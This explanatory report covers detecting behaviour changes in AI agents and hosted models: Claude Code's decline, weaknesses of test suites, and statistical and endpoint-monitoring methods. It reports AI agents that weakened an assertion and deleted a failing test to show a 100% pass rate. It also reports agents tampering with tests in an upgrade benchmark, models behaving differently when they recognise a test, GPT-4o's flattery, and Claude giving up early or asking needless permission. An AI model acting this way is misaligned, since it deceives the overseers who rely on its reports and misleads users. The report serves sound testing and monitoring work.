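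Anthropic credits users with helping it find the faults, particularly those who sent in sessions with the `/feedback` command or posted examples that others could reproduce. An engineer can't tell where to look from a complaint that Claude feels worse, but can use a complete session to rule out causes. Cherny read five sessions from one user and saw that every request had used high effort, so the lowered default could not have caused the problem. Claude had generated no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

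Cherny suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason in each turn, and suggested switching it off. One user reported a huge improvement, but another still got poor results. Anthropic's report of 23 April does not list adaptive thinking among the causes, so its account of the decline may be incomplete.

### The analysis of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed outside evidence came from a GitHub post by Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev identifies as a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the full analysis, with the same counts and a note that Claude produced it from benvanik's own data. The sessions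 therefore seem to come from one person's work on four projects.

The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. Up to 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit, but from 8 to 23 March it read only 2.0. Over the same periods, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. From early March, the text of Claude's reasoning gradually disappeared from the logs, so the analysis estimates the reasoning's length from a signature attached to each block. The estimated median length had already fallen by about two thirds in late February.

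Cherny confirmed two changes that could have affected how much Claude reasoned. Adaptive thinking became the default on 9 February, and medium effort became the default in early March. He rejected the analysis's main hypothesis, that Claude reasoned less because Anthropic had started to hide the reasoning, and said that hiding it changed only what users could see. Another hypothesis in the analysis was that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to server load. Techzine reports that Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar denied that the company weakens its models to cope with peak demand.

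InfoQ finds that the symptoms closely match the three causes in Anthropic's report, but the dates don't match well. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the earliest of those changes. The data end less than a week after the clearing fault began and two weeks before the word limits were introduced, so they could reflect only the lowered default and a few days of the clearing fault. Most of the fall came before any of the three changes and remains unexplained.

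Part of the decline may have come from changes in the user's work. The user ran one to three sessions at once in February, then five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. Reads per edit had also dropped from 21.8 in the first week of the data to 6.3 in the second, before any change that Anthropic has identified.

Another measure is weaker evidence than it looks. A script that catches phrases Claude uses when it gives up early or asks for needless permission went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user added each phrase to the script after an incident, so the script may have caught nothing earlier only because it did not exist yet.

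### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic's report announced these remedies:

- More of its staff will use exactly the version of Claude Code that the public has.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines. New software will make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model.
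- Changes that might make Claude less capable will get a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.
- The automated review tool will be able to read other repositories that bear on the code under review.
- A new account on X and threads on GitHub will explain product decisions.

The evaluations address the word limit most directly. Having staff use the public version would help with the clearing fault only if they also left their sessions idle for an hour. Anthropic did not announce a specific test for resumed sessions.

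There is little public evidence on whether the remedies have worked. Anthropic has kept high effort, which it also made the default for Opus 4.8 in late May. InfoQ writes that a Reddit user independently confirmed that the word limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, but InfoQ cites only that user's account.

Anthropic still shortens idle conversations. On 30 October it gave two of its desktop interfaces a feature that summarises idle conversations of more than 200,000 tokens and uses the summary if the cache has expired. On 4 November it removed a fix that had preserved earlier reasoning when users resumed conversations from certain older versions, and warned that Claude Code could now drop that reasoning. Two days later it added a setting that stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags, the switches a provider uses to turn functions on or off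 remotely.

An operator can find all three of these changes in the release notes, but reading the notes would not have been enough in April. The notes for version 2.1.101 list dozens of repairs but leave out its fix for the clearing fault.

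## Why do routine test suites miss changes in an agent's behaviour?

A test suite is a collection of small programs that run software on chosen inputs and compare the results with what its developers expect. Each comparison is called an assertion. For example, an assertion might be that an invoice for 5,200 euros goes to a person. A regression test is a test that a team repeats after a change to check that what worked before still works.

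*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how software is usually tested. A team writes many quick tests of single functions, fewer tests of parts working together, and a handful that test the whole program as a user would use it. When a developer submits a code change, an automated pipeline runs these layers of tests in turn and stops at the first layer that fails. Developers often replace a slow, expensive or unpredictable part with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers.

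Kohl and colleagues find that most agent testing happens in the top layer, where the team gives the agent a task and then has a person or a second model judge the answer, or computes a similarity score. A pass shows how the agent handled the inputs in the suite with the versions of the parts that ran, but it is little evidence of how the agent will behave with other inputs or versions.

### The invoice agent passes its tests

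Suppose the company in the invoice example has a suite of 40 test invoices, 12 of them for more than 5,000 euros. Its developers typed every amount with a decimal point and no thousands separator, as in "5200.00". They also replaced the parser, the library that turns a written amount into a number, with a mock that returns the correct amount for each test invoice. They did this so that a failed test would point to a fault in their own code.

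The faulty version of the library arrives overnight. If a developer runs the suite the next morning, the agent refers 12 invoices, approves 28 and passes all 40 tests, because the faulty library doesn't run during the tests.

Removing the mock would not be enough to catch the change, because the new version treats a point as a decimal mark and so reads "5200.00" correctly. Adding European invoices but keeping the mock would not catch it either, since the mock returns 5,200 however the supplier wrote the amount.

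| Test invoices | Mocked parser | Real parser, new version |
|---|---|---|
| All written like "5200.00" | Pass | Pass |
| Some written like "5.200,00" | Pass | Fail |

Even a suite with the real parser and European invoices could detect the fault only if it ran after the update. Nobody at the company changed any code that night, so nothing triggered the pipeline.

### Updates that do not start the tests

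Ordinary software has the same problem. On 19 July 2024, a routine update to CrowdStrike's security software caused a widespread outage by crashing customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why testing did not catch the fault.

Between releases of its program, CrowdStrike sends out data files with new detection rules. Each rule lists patterns to compare with values that describe what is happening on the computer. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. If a field contains a wildcard, anything matches, so the program does not need to inspect the value. The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, and their hand-picked rules all had a wildcard in field 21, so the missing value caused no trouble. The new type also passed a stress test, and the first rules that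 customers received had wildcards in that field too.

One of two new rules sent on 19 July had a specific pattern in field 21. A checking program assumed there would be 21 values and approved the rule. On customers' computers the list was shorter, so when the software looked for the 21st value, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed the machine.

CrowdStrike stresses that these files are configuration data, not code. Each new release of the program went through extensive tests for Microsoft's certification, using the latest rule files at the time, but the file that caused the crash did not yet exist. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before sending it out, even if an earlier rule of the same type has passed.

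An operator may not know when a provider replaces a hosted model, whereas CrowdStrike knew that it was sending an update. The replacement also doesn't trigger the operator's test pipeline. If the operator runs its suite on Friday and the provider replaces the model on Saturday, Friday's result describes a model that the agent no longer uses.

### Mocks and easy inputs

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the tests that come with ten popular open-source agents. It focused on the code in each harness that processes the model's output, for example by reading a tool request and deciding whether to carry it out. On average, the tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code.

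A test can run a line of code without detecting a fault in it, so the researchers also inserted small artificial faults. The tests caught 34% of them on average, from under 4% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 71% for Kimi Code, a coding agent. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran without any assertion failing.

All ten projects, including Kimi Code, use mocks extensively, so mocks alone do not make a suite weak. Kimi Code's developers built reusable tools that produce many kinds of realistic model replies, whereas a single prepared reply may test only the ordinary path through the code. But even a good mock cannot reveal a change in the part it replaces. If the provider changes the model, a mock of the model keeps returning the old replies.

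Those artificial faults were in the agents' own code. Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026), in *BreakGuard*, studied faults that come from library updates, using 89 real updates that had broken Java programs. They had three language models write tests for the places where each program calls the updated library, and told the models not to use mocks. A test detected the update if it passed with the old version of the library and failed with the new one.

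GPT-4o did best, with tests that detected 27 of the 89 updates (30%). Much of the shortfall came from tests that did not work, since GPT-4o produced at least one usable test for only 31 updates. Across all the models and settings, 3,566 tests detected an update, and 95% of these did so by crashing because the new library lacked something the program needed. Only 25 compared a value with the expected one. The tests therefore rarely caught changes like the one in the faulty invoice library, which returns a wrong number without crashing.

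The researchers then looked at 2,111 tests for updates that had escaped detection. In 78% of them, the test never loaded the broken part of the library. From the rest, they read 80 by hand:

- In 37, the library hid the problem. One logging library, for instance, silently discarded every message instead of reporting an error.
- In 32, the test suppressed the error itself or took a path that avoided the fault.
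- In 11, the inputs were too easy. One test used a function called `getString` only on text, although the update had changed what the function does with whole numbers.

The `getString` test, CrowdStrike's tests with wildcards and the tests on invoices with decimal points all missed faults because each ran the code only on inputs that the change did not affect.

The projects' existing tests had caught all 89 updates, which is how the updates got into the collection, and the researchers hid those tests from the models. BreakGuard's 30% therefore doesn't measure how often developers' own tests miss an update. Existing tests do miss some updates. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2026 report from Spotify about an automated library upgrade that passed the company's safety checks, then failed after deployment and affected users.

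### Short sessions that start fresh

Developers prefer short tests that start from the same clean state, because they use few resources and their failures are easy to reproduce. But these tests can miss faults that depend on what happened earlier, such as one in Claude Code that appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

Xiong and colleagues provide indirect evidence that tests neglect this kind of fault. They sampled 700 decision points in the ten harnesses and checked whether the tests had tried every outcome of each. The tests had done so for 38% of decisions about tool requests, 18% of decisions about recovering from errors, and 14% of decisions that coordinate the agent's work. A tool request has a fixed format that a developer can copy into a test, but the other decisions often depend on what has built up during a run. The study did not measure how long the test sessions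 lasted.

Changes are harder to catch when an agent has memory. The invoice agent that came to trust a supplier after three approvals went wrong only on the fourth night. A suite that clears the agent's memory before each test would miss this error because it only tests how the agent behaves on the first night.

The same limitation affected OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A flattering answer may please a user and do little harm once, but could affect the user's decisions if repeated for months.

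Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work.

### Checks that read only the final output

An agent can produce the right answer and still do something wrong along the way. Xiong and colleagues found an example in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. It saves a history of its actions and is supposed to replace passwords and other secrets with placeholders, but it saved a secret unchanged if the secret was in a list inside another list. A test that checked only whether the agent had completed its task would have missed this. To find the bug, a test had to create a realistic history with a nested secret and read the saved file. The developers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

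Kohl and colleagues recommend recording each model call, tool call and use of memory during a test, and writing assertions about those steps as well as about the answer. For the invoice agent, such a test could compare the amount that reached the model with the amount on the invoice. If the test ran the real parser, it would catch the misreading of an invoice for "1.250,00" even though the agent rightly approves that invoice.

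Trajectory checks have limits too. They could have missed the hidden copies of emails that postmark-mcp sent, because the copying happened inside the tool. A check that requires an exact sequence of steps also fails whenever the agent takes another acceptable route, and developers may learn to ignore it.

### Averages, and the decision to release GPT-4o

Teams often judge an agent by the share of tests it passes, because some failures are normal. Suppose the company tests its agent with the real parser on 200 invoices typical of a night's work, and accepts any score above 95%. After the faulty update, the agent still makes the right decision on 194 invoices, or 97%, and passes.

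Among the 20 invoices above 5,000 euros, though, it is right about only 14, or 70%. The six it gets wrong are all the large invoices with a thousands separator. The average is high because most invoices are small, but the company introduced the human check for the large ones.

The measurements OpenAI used before releasing its GPT-4o update had a different flaw. Flattery can raise them, so a worse model could score higher. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing their behaviour with that of users who still had the old one. It looked at combined figures for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use.

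OpenAI had other chances to notice the flattery. It had been discussing this risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Experienced staff also talked to each new model in sessions they called "vibe checks", but they were not explicitly testing for flattery, and some were more concerned about the new version's tone and style.

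The company therefore had to weigh good results from automated evaluations and A/B tests against the vague unease that some testers had reported. It released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting these results over the testers.

The testers look right in hindsight, but OpenAI does not say how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserved. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before releases and block a launch over concerns about behaviour, even if the evidence is not numerical and the A/B test looks good.

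### Agents that can change the tests

When an update makes a test fail, someone has to decide whether the software or the test is wrong. Companies increasingly give this job to AI agents, and an agent that can edit the tests can make a failing test pass without fixing the problem.

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) analysed 300 consecutive reports from a group of AI agents that wrote and repaired tests for a large business web application over 126 days. When a test failed, one agent rewrote it and another ran it again, up to 16 times. Lee sorted the work into ten groups of related tests, and in seven of them the agents eventually got every remaining test to pass.

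In one of the seven, an agent changed an assertion that a value must equal 5 to accept any non-zero number. In another, an agent repeatedly failed to repair one of two tests, then deleted it. The final report showed a 100% pass rate, which covered only the remaining test. Without these two groups, the success rate falls from 70% to 50%.

Lee classified the groups alone, and ten groups from one system are too few to estimate how often agents do this. But the cause is fairly clear. The repair agent was trying to make the tests pass, and it had no independent statement of what each test was for.

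*Update from Hell* uses a larger sample of 203 tasks from real projects, in which a coding agent must upgrade a library and repair the code that the new version breaks. Luo and colleagues judged the results with tests that the agents could not see. The best of ten combinations of model and harness solved 100 tasks (49%).

Across all ten combinations, 1,262 attempts failed. AI models that read the records labelled 397 of these as producing the wrong behaviour after the upgrade, and 71 (6%) as tampering with tests. These counts are approximate, because the two models that labelled the records first agreed only moderately, and a third settled their disagreements. Hidden tests decided the result, so an agent could not pass by tampering with the visible ones.

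Forbidding agents to edit tests would cause other problems. In 142 of the 203 tasks, the projects' own developers had changed existing tests or their supporting files to suit the new library. One upgrade changed how a database handles a sum too large for its usual whole-number format. The old test expected a larger number, and the new one expects an error. Two agents added code to preserve the old behaviour, which would probably have passed the old test but was wrong after the upgrade.

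An edit to a test may therefore be a necessary correction or a way to hide a fault, and the pass rate looks the same in both cases. Lee recommends that a person approve any change that removes a test or alters what it asserts.

### What better tests can fix

The objection that these tests were poor, and that good ones would have caught the faults, is largely right. CrowdStrike now tests each field of its rules with a specific pattern, which would have exposed the missing 21st value before release.

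Xiong and colleagues also show that targeted tests can find many more faults. Their program, HarnessTester, gives a language model information about the data and conditions that each part of the harness code expects, and has the model write tests for it. On 250 old bugs that the projects' tests at the time could not detect, HarnessTester found 43, while the best general-purpose tools found 2. In recent versions of the agents it found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers have confirmed 69 of those. It still missed 207 of the 250 old bugs, even though the researchers had specified which functions or classes contained them.

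For the invoice agent, the most useful improvement would be to run the real parser on real invoices. If 3% of past invoices are large ones with a thousands separator, a random sample of 40 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance. Nobody would have to think of the separator in advance. The tests would be slower, and the company would have to make sure the tests could not approve real payments.

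Better tests can also catch changes that tests miss when they use short sessions, check only final outputs or report only averages. Developers can start some tests from a saved history or a full memory, check the steps the agent takes, and report results for large invoices separately. Results from a smaller group of invoices are less certain, however, because chance affects them more.

Two of the causes affect even good test suites. A suite that runs only when the team changes its own code will miss an overnight library update, so the company also needs to run it on a timer or whenever a dependency changes. And if an agent can rewrite the tests without approval, it can weaken them, and improving the tests doesn't prevent that.

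Developers also don't write tests for problems they haven't thought of or don't think are worth testing. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations won't catch everything and that real use helps it find subtler problems.

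## How can a real change be told from chance variation?

On a normal night the invoice agent refers 20 of its 200 invoices to a person, and after the faulty library update it refers 14. One such night is weak evidence of a fault, because if every invoice had an independent 10% chance of referral, the agent would refer 14 or fewer on about 9% of normal nights, or nearly three times a month. To recognise the fault, the company has to know how much the number normally varies, and then collect enough invoices to distinguish the drop from that variation.

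### Why identical requests give different results

Much of the variation is deliberate. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

It then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how often less likely tokens are picked. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so many developers expect the same request to produce the same answer.

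In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even when it always picks the token with the highest score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each step rounds back down to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the order of its additions depends on the batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which token scores higher.

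Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which concluded that answers vary mainly because the load on the server changes, which changes the batch size. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to ordinary serving software and got 80 different answers. With software that always adds numbers in the same order, it got one answer, but the software ran more slowly.

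*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that even without batching, identical requests can produce different outputs when the server reuses stored work from an earlier request. The paper also cites a measurement in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

One different token can lead an agent to take a different action. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message several times. In one run it asks a clarifying question, in another it looks up the account, and in a third it recommends passing the case to a person. Each action returns different information, which goes into the next prompt, so the runs diverge further.

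Some providers let developers fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, but web pages and databases can still change. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed, the model, the prompt, the decoding settings and the numerical conditions on the server would fully determine a model's output. An operator who rents a hosted model controls only some of these, and has to treat variation from the rest as chance.

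### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an operator runs an agent the same number of times before and after a change and counts the successes. The two success rates will probably differ a little even if the change did not affect the agent's behaviour. A statistical test compares this difference with the differences that chance alone usually produces.

The operator has to choose two error rates. The significance level is how often the test raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. Power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size. With the common choices of 5% and 80%, the test gives a false alarm in one of 20 comparisons without a change and misses one in five real changes of the chosen size. If the success rate goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of runs needed on each side is approximately

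*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power.

| Change | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|
| Success falls from 93% to 71% | about 44 |
| Success falls from 90% to 87% | about 1,770 |
| Referrals fall from 10% to 7% | about 1,350 |

The top row uses an illustrative example from *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026). A support agent sends 93% of tickets to the right department on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updated the model. A team could confirm a fall that large in an afternoon. Confirming a fall of three percentage points takes about 40 times as many runs, because the formula for the number of runs divides by the square of the difference.

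The invoice agent takes seven nights to process 1,350 invoices. By then it has approved 42 large invoices that a person should have seen, worth more than 210,000 euros in total, and there is still a one-in-five chance that the comparison misses the fault. If the company has months of old records, it knows the normal referral rate almost exactly, and about 720 new invoices, or four nights, are enough.

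Choosing a better measure helps more than waiting longer. The company can use the purchasing system's records to pick out invoices above 5,000 euros and track the share of them that the agent refers. The fault reduces this share to 70%. If the share is normally 99%, the formula gives a sample size of about 21 large invoices, roughly one night's supply. But the company has to know in advance to watch large invoices.

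### When runs are not independent

The formula assumes that each run is independent of the others and has the same chance of success. Bhardwaj lists several ways this can fail. A provider may return a stored answer to a repeated request, which makes the agent look steadier than it is, or update the model during the test. The invoice agent's runs are not independent either, because one supplier's invoices all use the same format and the agent tends to misread all of them or none.

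If results come in groups of *m*, and the correlation between two results in the same group is *ρ*, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For invoices that arrive in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the company needs about 4,050 invoices, or three weeks of work. If it ignores the correlation, a test that is supposed to give a false alarm 5% of the time will give one about 26% of the time.

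Repeating one task many times causes a similar problem, because an agent may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests. A hundred runs of one of these tasks would give a success rate of 100% or 0% and reveal very little about how the agent does on other tasks. For a given budget, an operator usually learns more from new tasks than from repeats.

### Failures that have not happened yet

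If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* runs in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Fifty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the invoice agent makes a certain mistake on fewer than one invoice in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 invoices without that mistake, which would take 150 nights. After any update during those five months, the results from earlier nights might no longer count.

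### False alarms from repeated testing

An operator who runs a test at the 1% level every hour should expect about 88 false alarms a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. Testing many tasks at once also increases the number of false alarms. If a suite has 50 independent scenarios and the team tests each at the 5% level, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

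The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of *m* p-values with the significance level divided by *m*, the next smallest with the level divided by *m* − 1, and so on. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has changed. Stronger evidence requires more runs. To get only one false alarm a year from hourly tests, an operator would need a significance level of about 0.011%, which takes nearly three times as many runs per test as a level of 5%.

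People can also create false alarms by looking at the results too often. If someone checks after every run and stops as soon as the result is significant, the test has had many chances to reach significance by luck.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed. Suppose an operator wants to know whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall. The test keeps a running score:

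1. Each success subtracts 0.12 from the score, because successes are slightly more likely at 90% than at 80%. (The exact figure is the logarithm of 0.8/0.9.)
2. Each failure adds 0.69, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1, because failures are twice as likely at 80%.
3. If the score falls to −2.25, the operator stops and accepts that the agent is fine. If it rises to 2.89, the operator stops and concludes that the agent has become worse.
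4. Between those limits, the operator runs the agent again.

The test ends if the first twenty runs all succeed or the first five all fail. By Wald's approximation, it takes about 54 runs on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. Bhardwaj works through the same case and gives only 34 runs for an agent at 80%, but the formula in his paper also gives about 54. An agent whose true rate is near 85% takes longer, around 80 runs, because its results don't consistently favour either rate.

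Wald's test ends with a decision, whereas an unattended agent may need watching for months. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a sequential test that can continue indefinitely. It sends each new prompt to both the old and the new model, scores their answers for some behaviour, and places an imaginary bet that the scores will differ. It raises an alarm if the winnings reach 20 times the starting stake. If the models behave alike, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. Operators can also set a tolerance so that small differences don't count. However, the test needs the old model, and an operator can't query a hosted model after the provider has withdrawn it.

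### AgentAssay

AgentAssay, a free software library that applies these methods to agents, gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose an operator requires a success rate of at least 85%, and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, or 90%. The verdict is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, about 79% to 96%, includes 85%. If the agent succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85% and the agent passes. When AgentAssay compares two versions, it reports a decline only if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the operator has chosen.

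The library can also compare how the agent worked. It reduces each trajectory to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and how often it recovered from errors. It then tests whether the average fingerprint has changed. An agent that starts using a slower tool and still gets the right answers would have the same success rate but a different fingerprint.

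Bhardwaj tested the library with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, in 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs, 78% fewer than the 100 used by a fixed test. But every run in this comparison passed, which is the fastest way to conclude that an agent is fine. The reduction would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails.

The fingerprints detected changes in behaviour with 86% power, though other passages in the paper put the figure at 79% or 80%. Tests of the success rate had zero power, but the rate stayed at 100%, so there was no drop to detect. This makes the difference between the two methods less impressive than it sounds. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation.

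Bhardwaj also reports a 100% saving from analysing recorded runs instead of making new ones. This works for some checks, such as whether the tests have used every tool, but it can't show that a new version is worse than the old one. Bhardwaj acknowledges that comparing versions requires fresh runs of the new one.

By one estimate, a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15. Testing a whole agent with 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would therefore cost $25,000 to $75,000, which few operators could afford every day.

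### Testing the model on its own

Testing only the hosted model takes fewer resources. The operator sends fixed prompts to the endpoint, stores the answers, and later checks whether new answers come from the same distribution.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare an old and a new set of answers to 25 prompts. Each set has an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If one model produced both sets, an old answer should resemble a new answer about as much as it resembles another old one. The test statistic adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets, so a larger value suggests a change.

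In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected changes such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save money, a median of 77.4% of the time. It was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven differed from the model files Meta had released, some by more than a different model would have.

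*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports weaker results for the same test, which usually detected quantization only about 5% of the time in experiments with smaller models. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model at a reputable provider, and concluded that differences in serving software can produce false results. This is a serious objection to using the test to prove that a provider has swapped the model. It matters less to an operator who compares an endpoint with its own past behaviour, because a change in serving software can also alter what the agent does.

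*DiFR* (2025) summarises another approach, which compares each answer from the endpoint with about 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model on the tester's own computer. Testers can't use this approach on models whose files the provider keeps private.

*AgentProv* (2026) tests something closer to what an agent does. It presents the model with fixed situations and records which tool it chooses in each. The statistic is the squared difference between the old and new frequency of each choice, summed over all the situations. With enough samples, it can detect any change in the model's choices in those situations, but not changes in other situations.

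### Log-probability tracking

Some endpoints return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, as well as the chosen token. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 58%, someone who sees only the chosen tokens needs thousands of answers to notice, but someone who also sees the log probabilities can read the difference directly.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt that consists of the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, so they use a permutation test:

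1. They collect *N* responses from each of two periods, with *N* = 10 in their main experiments.
2. For each token *i*, they calculate its average log probability in the old responses, *a*ᵢ, and in the new ones, *b*ᵢ. If a response doesn't list a token, they use the lowest value in that response.
3. The statistic is the average gap over all *k* tokens, *S* = (1/*k*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.
4. They mix all 20 responses, split them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate *S* again. They repeat this many times.
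5. The p-value is the share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the real split is just another random split, so its *S* should not stand out.

To measure accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models, for example by training them slightly further or deleting some of their parameters. They compared their method with model equality testing and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

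| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is far clearer than the difference in accuracy, since the uncertainty ranges for the top two methods' accuracy overlap. But log-probability tracking was much more sensitive to some changes. It reliably detected when about one in 1,000 of a model's parameters had been deleted, whereas model equality testing needed half to be deleted. All three methods struggled to detect changes made with LoRA, a kind of training that makes only very small adjustments. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours.

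Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Testing each endpoint hourly at the 1% level would have produced about 45 false alarms a day. They instead used a much stricter rule. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

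They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, whose endpoints they watched for a combined 6.9 years. By the rule of three, finding none in that time is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.43 a year, and their strict detection rule would have missed small changes.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 apparent changes were real. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37, 34 were in models whose files anyone can download, so an operator can't assume that a public model stays the same when someone else runs it.

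### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for another cheap method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They use "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely output.

Near-ties are sensitive because of the temperature in the formula for token probabilities. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each appears half the time, and then a small change to the model raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. At that temperature, a token that was already well ahead would have won every time both before and after the change.

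The researchers prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, and shrinks to zero if one token is the most likely. Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and fluctuations on busy servers make them common enough to use.

The method finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline. A later check needs only three new answers per prompt. In tests on altered versions of nine small models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best alternative that also used only the model's answers scored 0.61 at that price.

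The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints serving 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 76% after 2,000. The figure reached 78% when they included models that must generate some reasoning before they answer, though each check on those models costs more.

Those percentages show where the method could work. To find out how many endpoints changed, the team had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days, and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two others may have been similar replacements.

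Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate found by log-probability tracking. The two rates come from different endpoints and different detection rules, and 23 days is a short period, so the difference isn't evidence that changes are becoming more frequent.

### What an endpoint test cannot show

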